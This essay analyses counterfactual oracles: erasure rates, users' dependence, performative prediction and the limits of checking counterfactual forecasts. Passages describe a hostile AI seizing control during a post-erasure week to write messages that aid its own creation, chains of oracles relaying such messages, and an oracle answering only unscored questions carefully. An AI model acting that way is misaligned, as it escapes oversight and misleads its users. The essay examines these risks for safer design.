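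A poor source of randomness can become worse as erasures become rarer. Suppose the system erases an answer whenever a temperature sensor gives an unusually high reading, and half of the variance in the readings comes from the weather and half from electrical noise. If both follow a normal distribution, an erasure rate of 1% means that the weather during erasures is on average about 1.9 standard deviations hotter than usual. Raising the threshold to get a rate of one in a million increases that average to about 3.5 standard deviations. An oracle asked about ice cream sales would then be predicting sales in an extreme heatwave. The system could instead erase an answer when twenty flips of a quantum coin all land heads, which is almost exactly as rare but gives no information about the weather.

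In an online discussion of such schemes, one participant worried that an AI acting as if its message had been lost would take strange ideas seriously, such as that its users could read the message anyway. The proposer's reply resembles the argument about the thermodynamic miracle. A leak is very unlikely even given an erasure, so the AI has little reason to plan for one until it sees people react to the message. The oracle that Armstrong and O'Rourke designed has shut down by then. Making erasures rarer doesn't make this problem worse, because the chance that an erased answer leaks need not depend on how often the system erases answers.

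### People who rely on the answers

A random draw keeps the past the same whether or not an answer is erased, but how people respond to an erasure can still depend on how rare erasures are. A company that loses one forecast in ten has a reason to keep its own analysts, while one that loses one in a million may have dismissed them years ago and may make worse decisions when a forecast doesn't arrive.

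The missing forecast may also alarm people. Investors would treat it as routine at an erasure rate of one in ten, but at one in a million, with the fault rate in the table, they would be right to suspect a fault, and some might sell their shares. Publishing the log of the draw would help by showing investors that the answer was missing by chance. People might also act on a guess at the hidden answer, so the oracle could still influence the outcome through its reputation.

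Medicine offers some evidence about what happens when people lose help they are used to. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In a study published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that began using such a system in late 2021. According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, the centres then randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without the system. The later procedures without AI resemble erasures because the doctors lost the system's help on some patients while still having it on others.

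The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). In The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk said the drop appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, all of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Romańczyk suspected that overreliance on AI was partly responsible, according to Fortune (2025), which also cites earlier evidence of overreliance on automation in aviation.

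After AI was introduced, patients were randomly assigned to be examined with or without it, but the researchers compared two periods. This is an important weakness because differences in the patients, the season or longer trends could explain some or all of the fall. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who gave several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone. The study also covered only one country, and the search behind *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of lost skills.

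A later trial in Norway found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of 5 millimetres or more. Among the six most experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after AI was removed. Among the seven with less experience, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after AI was removed, but the change from before to after was not statistically significant. Some doctors in each group got better and some got worse.

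These results don't rule out the Polish finding. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes an odds ratio as low as 0.76, which would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so their results are especially uncertain. They had also gained more than a year of experience by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

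The studies also measured different things. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Norwegian doctors no longer had AI at all in the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other patients. They suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after the AI is removed. If so, the Polish study is the better guide to erasures, because an oracle's users lose a single answer while they still depend on all the others. The hold-out patients that Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose would be in a similar position, since their doctors would be using the risk score on everyone else.

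Neither study varied how often the help was missing, so they don't show how much worse people would cope with a missing answer if they lost one in 10,000 instead of one in 100. At most, they show that outcomes without help can change once people are used to having it.

### Training at one rate and using another

A made-up example shows how the erasure rate could matter. Suppose company 20's managers gradually forget how to plan without a forecast. If they forgot completely, an erasure would reduce the profit from 6 to 3. The share of their skill that remains after k questions is e^(−k/1000), and an erasure restores it by giving them practice. Using the average gap of 1/ε questions between erasures gives

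T(ε) = 6 − 3(1 − e^(−1/(1000ε)))

The profit after an erasure is then 5.97 at an erasure rate of 10%, 5.71 at 1%, 4.10 at 0.1% and 3.00 at 0.01%. Most of the change happens when the gap between erasures is about as long as the time people take to forget. At lower rates, the profit levels off at 3 because managers have already forgotten everything by the time an erasure happens.

This is a problem for developers who erase many answers early and few later, which would be the most efficient schedule if the world didn't change. An oracle trained with 1% of answers erased would learn about people who were still used to working without it, and would answer 5.71. If the developers then reduced the rate to 0.01%, the correct answer would gradually fall to 3.

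Random selection doesn't protect against this change, because its guarantee covers only cases drawn under the same conditions. People may respond to an erasure next year differently than they did last year, when erasures were 100 times as common.

Continued learning should eventually correct the oracle, as *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* suggests for other changes in the world. But a lower erasure rate also slows the correction. Suppose the oracle learned from 10,000 erasures in its first million questions. If the erasure rate then drops to 0.01%, the next million questions add only about 100 more. If the oracle gives every example equal weight, its answer falls only from 5.71 to 5.68. Developers could discard the old examples, but the oracle would then have only about 100 to learn from.

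They could look for the problem in advance by giving separate groups of users different erasure rates. If individual profits vary with a standard deviation of 1, telling 5.97 apart from 5.71 would take about 240 erasures in each group, or about 24,000 questions in the group with the 1% rate. Extrapolating from those two rates would be risky, though, because the profit falls by 0.26 between 10% and 1% but by 1.61 between 1% and 0.1%. Separate groups would also be possible only where one group's forecasts have little effect on another's, which might be true of hospitals but not of investors in the same stock market.

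Whether the answer of 5.71 is a mistake depends partly on what users wanted to know. Armstrong gives the example of asking for Google's share price next month if nobody sees the oracle's answer, and he suggests that this would reveal the company's "true value". If traders have come to depend on the oracle, the price after a very rare erasure may mainly reflect their confusion. An oracle trained when erasures were common could then give a more useful number, although it would score worse in the next erasure.

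### Asking again

People whose answer is erased will look for another one, even though Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid them to ask a second oracle the same question. In Armstrong's sample question about Google, the programmers also promise not to ask any oracle the question again for a month.

Breaking the rule occasionally does little harm, but the harm grows quickly. Suppose users ask the same oracle again after a share s of erasures, and give up if they lose the second answer too. With *a* = s(1 − ε) as the share of erasures after which they read a replacement, the oracle's answer for company 20 settles at

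x = (6 − 1.8*a*) / (1 − 0.6*a*)

If the erasure rate is very low, the answer is about 6.2 when users ask again after 10% of erasures and 9.5 after 90%.

The erasure rate has a small direct effect, because at a lower rate the second answer is more likely to reach its readers. Its effect on s could be larger, but the direction isn't clear. People who almost never lose an answer may ask again at once because they have no other way to cope, but people who lose one in ten may get into the habit of asking everything twice.

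In another online discussion, a participant questioned whether asking a second oracle would do any harm. In one example, a person will succeed at a project unless an oracle predicts failure. The second oracle is scored only if both answers are erased, so it predicts success. If the first oracle's answer is erased, the person hears either this prediction or nothing, and succeeds in both cases. The first oracle therefore also predicts success, and neither oracle makes a harmful forecast.

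This works because a prediction of success doesn't change the outcome, but company profits respond to every forecast. Suppose several oracles stand in a line, and users whose answer is erased ask the next oracle. The last oracle answers 6. At an erasure rate of 1%, the one before it answers about 7.8, the one before that 8.9, and the next 9.5. An ordinary predictor retrained on the results of its own forecasts moves toward 10.5 in almost the same steps. With a long enough line, the first oracle's answer approaches 10.5 at any erasure rate below 100%, because users almost always get an answer from one of the oracles.

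The participant saw part of this problem. An endless line of oracles would have no case without a forecast, so nothing would anchor the predictions. A finite line seemed to offer nothing the developers couldn't get by adjusting the erasure rate of a single oracle.

Another suggestion was to have the oracle assume that all its future answers, not just the current one, would go unread. Users could then ask again as often as they liked without changing the target. The objection was that the oracle would then be predicting an odd world in which a user keeps asking the same question and never gets a reply. Such a user would probably become very frustrated, which would affect every prediction. It seemed better to discourage people from asking again.

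### Promises about what follows an erasure

Users can promise in advance what they will do if the answer is erased, as well as forbidding certain reactions. Armstrong gives the example of choosing among a million research projects on AI safety. The users promise that if the answer is erased, they will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare their work. They ask the oracle which team would most consistently do better than the others. The promise makes their reaction predictable, and carrying it out produces the result needed to score the oracle's answer.

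A participant in his contest proposed a more general promise. If the answer is missing, the users will spend a week watching events and then write the most useful message they can to their past selves. The oracle must predict that message, which might contain scientific papers or the locations of disasters.

Such promises can become less credible as erasures become rarer. Users who erase an answer every week can show that they keep their word, but those who expect one erasure in a million questions may have no record, and the people who made the promise may have left before an erasure happens. If there is only a 30% chance that users will fund the two teams, the oracle has to give most weight to the case where they don't. Another contestant, writing about a different kind of oracle, suggested doing the promised experiments before switching the oracle on and hiding the results from it. This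 would remove the doubt, but users would have to pay for the experiments every time, not just after an erasure.

A more serious danger with the weekly message is that a hostile AI could take control during that week, write the message itself, and use it to help bring about its own creation in the world where people read the answer. The AI would have to be willing to act for the benefit of a version of itself in another possible world. A 1% chance of such a takeover during the week would put about 1% of the predicted messages under the AI's control. That share is the same at every erasure rate, since it depends only on what happens after an erasure.

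Several oracles with overlapping prediction periods could make this worse by passing a dangerous message back from one to the next. The participant who raised the problem accepted a partial solution, in which users stop using all oracles for N days whenever they lose an answer that looks N days ahead. This breaks the chain, but it doesn't help if the hostile AI appears within the period covered by a single forecast.

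The pause makes the oracles unavailable much of the time unless erasures are rare. Suppose people ask 100 questions a day and each erasure stops every oracle for 30 days. At an erasure rate of 1%, the oracles would work for about one day and then stop for 30, so they would be unavailable 97% of the time. At one in 10,000, they would be unavailable 23% of the time, and at one in a million, 0.3%. The formula for choosing an erasure rate leaves out this downtime because it counts only one lost answer per erasure. A pause also changes what the oracle predicts, since company 20 has to manage for a month without any forecasts.

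### Insurance against erasures

The same participant suggested paying for these pauses with "erasure insurance". Users would pay a small premium for every question, and the insurer would compensate them if they lost the answer. For a payout of K, the fair premium is εK, so $1 million of cover costs $10,000 per question at an erasure rate of 1% and $1 at a rate of one in a million.

Compensation for an erased answer could make people less likely to ask again, and it could pay for analysts to do the work the oracle would have done. Another participant, in a related discussion, suggested that a large enough payout could fund huge projects in the erasure world, such as global physics experiments, and the oracle would predict the results for users whose answers were not erased. At an erasure rate of one in 100,000, a $10 million experiment would add only $100 to the average cost of a question.

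That plan relies on an oracle that already knows a great deal, because it would see the result of only one such experiment in every 100,000 questions. The payout can also distort the forecast, because if company 20 receives the money, its profit after an erasure will include it. If users keep the premium at $1 per question, the fair payout is 1/ε dollars, which grows from $100 at an erasure rate of 1% to $1 million at one in a million. A payout that covers only the loss would change the profit less, but somebody would have to estimate the loss without knowing what the missing answer would have been worth.

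Large payouts also give people a reason to fake erasures. With a fault rate of one in 100,000 and an erasure rate of one in a million, an insurer that paid for every missing answer would have to charge 11 times the fair premium for erasures alone. It could instead pay only when the log showed a random draw, but that would give fraudsters a reason to falsify the log, and the scorer relies on the same log. Rarer erasures would therefore tend to raise q while lowering ε.

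One proposal for increasing users' power in the erasure world shows how easily an erasure can also change the past. The participant suggested defining an erasure as the event that a randomly chosen string happens to be a useful, constructive proof that P = NP, a famous open problem in computer science. Such a proof might let people find answers to many hard problems about as easily as they can check them, so users would have extraordinary resources after every erasure. But this erasure could happen only if P equals NP, so the oracle would have to assume a mathematical claim that may be false.

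### As the erasure rate approaches zero

Some changes in the erasure world disappear at low erasure rates. Suppose each of the 26 companies has its own draw. At an erasure rate of 10%, company 20's profit when its forecast is erased comes from a market in which two or three other forecasts are usually missing too. The chance that people read all 25 of the other forecasts is 7% at that rate, 78% at a rate of 1%, and more than 99% at 0.01%. As erasures become rarer, company 20 is almost always the only company without a forecast in its erasure world. It may do worse there if investors prefer companies with forecasts, but reducing the rate further then has little effect.

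The loss of skill also levels off as erasures become rarer. In the example of the forgetful managers, company 20 makes 3 after an erasure when the erasure rate is 0.01%, and almost exactly the same when the rate is one in a million. Developers who planned to use the lower rate could therefore train the oracle at the higher one and get 100 times as many examples without teaching it about a different world. But they would need to know that people had already become fully dependent, and dependence could take years to develop.

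If the probability of accidental faults stays the same, their share of missing answers keeps rising as ε falls, rather than leveling off in this way. At ε = 0 it reaches 100%, so the only records of people managing without an answer come from crashes and break-ins, when company 20 makes 2 instead of 6.

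## Whether other data can replace erasures in training

Crashes and break-ins make poor training examples, so developers who want to erase few answers or none need another source of information about the erasure world. They might use records from before the oracle existed, answers to questions nobody needs, answers that people have read, or the general knowledge in a pre-trained model. All of these share a basic weakness, a lack of overlap.

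### What overlap requires

Let x stand for everything the oracle knows about a question when it answers. Overlap is the condition

0 < P(E | x) < 1

for every x that users might ask about. Training a counterfactual oracle requires only the left half of the condition, some chance of erasure, because read answers never receive a score.

If P(E | x) is above zero, developers can estimate E(F | E, x) by averaging the outcomes of erased questions of that kind, and with enough questions the average converges to the right value. If P(E | x) is zero, they have nothing to average. They must extrapolate from other questions or from read answers, and more data of the same sort will not show whether the extrapolation is right.

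*Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) distinguishes this structural gap from a random one, in which a kind of case could have appeared in the sample but didn't. At an erasure rate of 0.1%, for example, 200 questions about shipping have an 82% chance of including no erasures. Asking more questions will fill a random gap, and a statistical model can substitute for the missing data in the meantime. Using a model to fill a structural gap requires the much stronger assumption that the model is correct where there are no data to test it.

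Statisticians sometimes drop the cases without overlap, which *Local Gaussian process extrapolation for BART models with applications to causal inference* (2022) calls trimming. An oracle whose users erased only answers about small companies could likewise refuse questions about large ones, but if they erased nothing, it would have to refuse every question.

### Records from before the oracle

Old records date from before anyone read the oracle's forecasts. In the toy problem, they would show company 20 making 6, which is the right answer. As Hudson and Treutlein pointed out, such records don't determine how an oracle will treat its own influence once it has some. They also go out of date. In the earlier example of drift, the correct answer moves by 1 over 100,000 questions, or two years at 50,000 questions a year. An oracle that relied on two-year-old records would have a squared error of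 1 from drift alone, which makes its answers no more useful than giving no answer. With four-year-old records, the squared error would be 4.

An unnoticed change can do as much damage. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. On old records kept out of training, it scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the developers then ran it on new patients for about five months, without showing doctors its predictions, it scored 0.50 and classified every kidney as needing surgery.

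The new patients were younger, but adjusting for age barely helped. The main problem was that the old images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the developers processed all the images the same way, the score rose to 0.85, even though they still trained the model only on old records. Those records contained most of what the model needed, but the developers needed hidden predictions on new patients to find the fault.

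### Sealed answers

A silent trial amounts to an erasure rate of 100% for a limited period before anyone relies on the model. Hospitals use silent trials in other fields too. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a system that ran in "shadow mode", with its results hidden from radiologists. Practice varies, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance for such trials.

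A silent period for an oracle would supply erased answers to the questions that matter, but it would cause a delay. It would also show how people manage before they come to depend on the oracle. The forgetful managers of company 20 would still make a profit of 6 during the silent period, whereas their profit after a rare erasure eventually falls to 3.

After launch, developers could seal the oracle's answers to questions nobody needs answered. For example, the oracle might forecast the profits of thousands of obscure companies while the scorer stored the answers. But, like erasing only unimportant answers, this gives up overlap, so the method depends on how well the oracle generalizes to the questions people care about.

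The network that Armstrong and O'Rourke trained would generalize badly. It has a separate on/off input for each of the 26 companies, so training on companies 14 to 26 would teach it almost nothing about company 1. A network that received the company's number instead could learn that profit falls by 1 from each company to the next and extrapolate correctly, but real companies don't follow such a simple pattern. Investors also don't expect a forecast about an obscure company, so its outcome can't show what happens when they expect a forecast and don't get one.

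The oracle might also recognize the useless questions and answer only those carefully. Developers could prevent this by asking users for more questions than they need and choosing at random which answers to release. That would restore overlap, but only because the withheld answers would be ordinary erasures, though users would lose less from each one because they had submitted spare questions.

A published forecast can contaminate both sealed and erased answers. This would happen if developers secretly tested a new version of the oracle while users kept reading the old version's answers.

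### Correcting the answers people read

Read answers are by far the most plentiful data, so it would be useful to subtract the effect of publication from their outcomes. Suppose an oracle already gives the right answers, and its developers stop erasing them and hope to keep it up to date this way. Let a be a company's erased profit and p the published forecast. The outcome of a read answer is then

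F = 0.7a + 0.6p

The developers don't know these coefficients. If the oracle always publishes its estimate, then p = a and F = 1.3a. For company 20, every record shows a forecast of 6 and a profit of 7.8. The company might have made 7.8 without the forecast, or the forecast might have created the whole profit. Any split in between fits the records equally well.

Random noise in the published figure lets the developers distinguish between explanations that otherwise fit the data equally well. If they publish 5 on some occasions and 7 on others, company 20 makes a profit of 7.2 or 8.4. A difference of 2 in the forecast changes the profit by 1.2, so the coefficient is 0.6. They can then extend the line to p = 0, where it gives a profit of 4.2, or 0.7a.

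But the erased profit is 6, so the correction replaces a figure that was 1.8 too high (7.8) with one that is 1.8 too low (4.2). The mistake is to treat silence as a forecast of zero. Investors who read that a company will earn nothing react differently from investors who read nothing. In the toy problem, silence has the same effect as publishing a forecast of 3, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 3 = 6. The developers cannot learn this from read answers, however much they vary the published figure, because none of those answers was silence.

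Developers could estimate the missing number from a few erasures if the erased profit is the same multiple of 0.7a for every company. They could learn the 26 values of 0.7a from read answers and use the erasures only to estimate the multiple. Suppose profits have random noise with a variance of 1, and the developers have enough read answers to know those 26 values almost exactly. They would then need about 100 erasures to reach a squared error of 0.01, by the earlier rule for linear models, compared with 2,600 to learn 26 unrelated profits. They would need more erasures to check that the multiple is the same for every company.

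### Predicting from predictions

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, studied the general version of this problem. They train a second model to predict the outcome from both the facts of a case and the prediction that people saw. They want it to learn

M(x, p) = E(F | x, do(p))

where do(p) means that somebody sets the published prediction to p, whatever the facts of the case. They proved that the data can't determine M if the original prediction is a fixed function of x, because each kind of case then comes with only one prediction.

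They found three conditions under which the data can determine it. One is randomness in the predictions, as in the noisy forecasts for company 20. Another is that the published prediction depends on x in a more complicated way than the outcome otherwise would. For example, if the oracle published a + 0.02a², the read profit would be 1.3a + 0.012a², and dividing 0.012 by 0.02 gives 0.6. This works only if the developers know that a company's own prospects don't follow a similar curve.

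The remaining condition is that predictions change in steps while everything else varies smoothly. Suppose the oracle rounds its forecasts to the nearest 10. Companies with erased profits of 14 and 15 get forecasts of 10 and 20, and make 15.8 and 22.5, a difference of 6.7. Neighbouring companies with the same forecast differ by only 0.7, so the other 6 must come from the extra 10 in the forecast. Here too, the method assumes that the effects of the facts and the forecast add together.

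Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these conditions on US census income data, to which they added simulated effects of publication. They trained the second model on 200,000 examples and then changed the system that made the published predictions. When the original predictions were a fixed linear function of the facts, the second model attributed the whole outcome to the prediction, and after the change it did worse than a model that did not use predictions. When the original predictions included random noise, were rounded, or came from a more complicated predictor, the second model did as well as a model trained directly on the new conditions.

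Even a little noise was enough, but errors grew as the new predictions moved further from the old ones, so they recommend changing a system gradually. They also assume that one person's prediction doesn't affect anyone else's outcome, which would rarely be true in a stock market.

These conditions would apply to an oracle if the developers treated a blank as one more possible value of p. Overlap would then require some blanks in the training data, so some answers would have to be erased.

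Later work looks at how much data it takes to detect an effect of publication at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, assign yes-or-no predictions at random and compare the outcomes. If a fraction α₀ of cases turns out positive after a "no" and α₁ after a "yes", they estimate that each group needs at least

N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2(α₀ − α₁)²)

cases, where s = α₀ + α₁. Detecting a change from 50% to 60% takes about 190 cases per group, and a change from 50% to 51% takes about 19,200. Even these figures are optimistic, because at that size the expected difference only just reaches the usual threshold for significance, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time. Both groups also receive a prediction. If any forecast at all reassured investors by the same amount, this test would find nothing.

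### Asking people before they read the forecast

In *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) model outcomes with one function when people see a prediction and another when they don't. They prove that data from the first situation alone can't determine what happens in the second.

Their solution is to measure how people would act without the prediction. A doctor writes down the treatment they intend to give, then sees the prediction and makes the final decision. The patient still benefits from it. If z is the intended action, then

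E(F | x, unread) = Σ E(F | x, z, read) × P(z | x, unread)

where the sum runs over the possible actions. For company 20, suppose a forecast affects profit only through the amount investors put in, and read answers show that the profit is 4.2 plus that amount. If investors say, before seeing the forecast, that they would put in 1.8, the erased profit is 6. The developers have found the right answer without erasing anything.

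The method works only if the measured variables account for the whole effect of publication. The actions people would take without a forecast must also sometimes occur when answers are read. Investors put in as little as 1.8 only after reading a forecast of 3, so if the oracle never publishes a forecast that low, the developers are extrapolating again. People's stated intentions may also be unreliable, since someone who will see the forecast in a minute has little reason to think hard beforehand.

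Boeken and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which a warning system cut the rate of bad outcomes from about 50% to about 3%. The method correctly predicted that carelessly retraining the system would undo this improvement, and it accurately estimated the risk people would face without warnings. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that the right variables may be hard to measure in practice.

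*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proposes a related idea, asking the oracle for a separate forecast for each possible reaction. For example, the oracle might forecast what company 20 will earn if investors put in 1.8 and if they put in 3.6. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) explains that fixing the reaction removes the forecast's effect on the outcome, but that a predictor can still misreport to influence which reaction occurs. As in a decision market, the forecast for 1.8 would also go untested if investors never put in so little.

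### Telling a language model that nobody will read its answer

A pre-trained language model has a better chance than a small network of predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer, because its training text describes bank runs, elections and markets, with and without influential forecasts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes treating such models as predictors of the world and describing to them the situation they should predict, but warns that this could create potentially fatal safety problems. An oracle's users could describe a world in which nobody reads the answer. Hudson and Treutlein think a model might then predict that world, if it generalizes as desired.

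These models are now very good at ordinary forecasting. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which was not statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. An oracle whose answers are never erased faces an extreme form of that challenge, because its forecasts are conditional on an erasure that never happens.

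A model needs broad knowledge of the world to score well on ordinary questions, but it doesn't need to be able to leave out the effect of its own forecast, because on most questions that effect is tiny. Suppose an event has a 30% chance if nobody reads the forecast and a 32% chance if people do. Giving one figure when the other is correct adds only 0.0004 to the model's expected squared error. If publication raises the chance from 30% to 60%, the same mistake adds 0.09. But if only one question in 100 is like that, the average error rises by 0.0009, which a forecasting contest would be unlikely to detect.

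Scores on answers that were read can hide the problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) studies prediction rules that shape outcomes and still produce valid forecasts.

The obvious experiment would give a model the same questions twice, saying in one version that its forecast will be published and in the other that nobody will read it. No such study appears to have been published. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest evidence. In that study, nine models were told to use only knowledge from before 2023 and then asked about later events. Some of these events had happened before the models' training data ended, so the models probably knew the results. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done no better on these events than on ones they could not have known about, but it closed only 48% of that gap.

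Differences in question difficulty might explain some of the gap, so the researchers also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had an average squared error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier. The two models did about equally well on events that neither could have known about. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics.

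The models' written reasoning gave little sign of this. About 98% or more of it didn't mention later events, and the models trained specifically for reasoning had cleaner explanations but larger gaps. So developers who ask an oracle to assume that nobody reads its answer can't confirm from its reasoning that it made that assumption.

This evidence is indirect, because ignoring a remembered fact differs from imagining that a forecast stays secret, and a model might be better at the second. The tested models also date from 2025 or earlier. But even a model that followed the instruction perfectly would need to know how much publishing a forecast changes the outcome. General knowledge may suggest that a trusted forecast raises profits, but it won't supply the coefficient of 0.6, especially for an oracle that people trust more than any earlier forecaster.

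The training text will also change once people rely on an oracle, because later models will learn from news and company accounts in which company 20 makes 7.8. Filtering by date would help, although *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months beyond its stated cutoff. A strict filter would leave only old records, which have the same problem of drift.

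General knowledge is more promising as a starting point for training on erasures. In the earlier cost model, the squared excess error after n erasures is 100/n, so a pre-trained model that starts with a squared excess error of 0.5 is as accurate as an oracle trained from scratch on 200 erasures. Developers would still need some erased answers to find out whether the model's squared excess error was 0.5 or 5.

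### Extrapolating from several erasure rates

Developers who give separate groups of users different erasure rates could try to extrapolate to a lower rate. Researchers use a similar method to study treatments that affect people who don't receive them, such as a new feature on a social network. *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (2022) proposes treating a larger share of people at each step, fitting a polynomial to the average outcomes and extending the curve to the case where everyone is treated. A straight line needs two different shares, a quadratic needs three, and so on.

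Extending the curve also magnifies random errors. *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (Cortez-Rodriguez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2024) gives the increase in variance as a factor of (β/t)^(2β), where β is the degree of the polynomial and t is the largest share treated. If researchers treat at most 15% of people, the factor is about 44 for a straight line, 32,000 for a quadratic and 64 million for a cubic.

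An oracle's developers need to extrapolate a shorter distance, from rates such as 5% and 10% down to almost zero. A straight-line extrapolation gives the estimate 2T(5%) − T(10%), where T is the erased profit at each rate. The variance of this estimate is only five times that of a single measurement. A straight line would be correct if, for example, each missing forecast about another company changed company 20's profit by a fixed amount.

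Extrapolation would be badly wrong for the forgetful managers. A straight line through their profits at erasure rates of 10% and 1% gives 5.69 at 0.01%, but the true figure is 3.00. Plotting the same two profits against the average gap between erasures doesn't help, because the line then gives a loss of about 22.

Knowing the right kind of curve might not be enough either. Suppose the developers know that skill fades exponentially, but can't tell whether profit falls towards 3 with a forgetting time of 1,000 questions or towards 0 with a forgetting time of 2,000. At an erasure rate of 1%, the predicted profits differ by only 0.007. If individual profits have a standard deviation of 1, distinguishing the two possibilities would take about 75,000 erasures, or 7.5 million questions. At 0.01%, the predicted profits are 3.00 and 0.04. Once a group of users had adjusted to that rate, ten erasures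 would easily be enough to distinguish the possibilities, and would take about 100,000 questions to collect.

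## Whether predictions about a world that never occurs can be checked

Ten erasures can settle such a question because each one shows what company 20 makes when nobody reads its forecast. Developers who never erase an answer never see those outcomes. Whether they can still check the oracle depends on whether they want to check one answer that people have read, the oracle's average accuracy, or the forecasts of an oracle whose answers always reach their readers.

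### One answer that people have read

Suppose people read a profit forecast of 6 for company 20, and the company then makes 7.8. The forecast was about a year in which nobody read it, and that year can no longer happen. The actual profit doesn't show whether the forecast was exactly right, too high or too low.

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Holland gives each unit u, such as a person or a company, two potential responses. One is Y_t(u), the response to a treatment t, and the other is Y_c(u), the response to an alternative c. The effect of the treatment on that unit is

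Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

and nobody can observe both terms. *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of Joyce, a patient who lives for another four years after standard treatment. She would have died after one year if she had had a new kind of surgery, but her doctors will never learn this. For company 20, reading the forecast is the treatment and the effect is 7.8 − 6 = 1.8, but a read answer reveals only the 7.8.

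Holland's definition requires only that a unit could have received either treatment, even if nobody could arrange it in practice. Company 20 therefore has an erased profit even if the system never erases anything, but the developers have no way to find out what that profit is.

Holland describes two ways around the problem. The "scientific" solution assumes that things stay the same. Someone who flicks a switch and sees a light come on concludes that it would otherwise have stayed off, which is reasonable unless the light has been flickering by itself. Developers would use this solution if they compared this year's forecast with company 20's profit after an erasure last year. The "statistical" solution estimates averages from different units, some of which received t and some c, rather than the effect in an individual case. In Holland's view, both depend on untestable assumptions.

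### The average over many answers

Developers can check the oracle statistically by erasing answers at random, which lets them estimate its average loss on all its answers. For example, they can learn that its squared error averages 0.5 without learning the error of any particular answer that people read.

Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, draws on Karl Popper's philosophy of science to describe a way to falsify theories that only give probabilities. One natural test is calibration. If an oracle often gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them should happen when its answer is erased. If it fails this test over thousands of erasures, its theory of the erasure world is false, even though no single outcome contradicted it. If answers are never erased, there are no cases to test.

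### Two theories with the same record

Now suppose that the system never erases an answer, and that the developers are considering two theories about company 20. Both correctly say that the company makes 4.2 + 0.6p after people read a forecast of p. Theory A says that it makes 6 if they read nothing, and theory B says 9. Let D be the complete record of published forecasts and profits. The theories give D the same probability, so by Bayes' rule

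P(A | D) / P(B | D) = P(A) / P(B)

Reading a million answers leaves the odds unchanged, but if profits vary with a standard deviation of 1, a single erasure would typically shift them by a factor of about 90 towards the correct theory.

The same argument works for any predictor. Changing only its forecasts for cases where its answer is erased produces a rival that gets the same result on any score, loss or statistical test that uses only read answers. A larger network or a better scoring rule doesn't help, because the record is the same. Developers who prefer theory A must be relying on something other than the record, such as a belief that silence affects investors much as a modest forecast would.

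An oracle that uses theory A publishes 6, and company 20 makes 7.8. An oracle that uses theory B publishes 9, and the company makes 9.6. The two oracles leave different records, but neither record is evidence against either theory, because both theories predict each result given the number published.

A theory about what happens when the answer is erased can still fail if it also makes a false claim about what happens when the answer is read. Suppose a third theory says that forecasts never affect profits, so company 20 makes 6 in every case. The profit of 7.8 refutes this theory, but it doesn't refute the claim that the profit is 6 when the answer is erased, which theory A also makes.

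### Dawid and Pearl on what nobody can observe

Statisticians disagree about how far to trust reasoning about unobservable outcomes. Dawid (2000), in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, argued that counterfactuals are unnecessary and potentially misleading for predicting the effects of an action, because nobody can test assumptions about them. Dawid recommended Bayesian decision analysis instead, which weighs the probable consequences of each available action. Counterfactuals matter for deciding what caused something that has already happened, but Dawid warned that the answer may remain ambiguous however much data there is.

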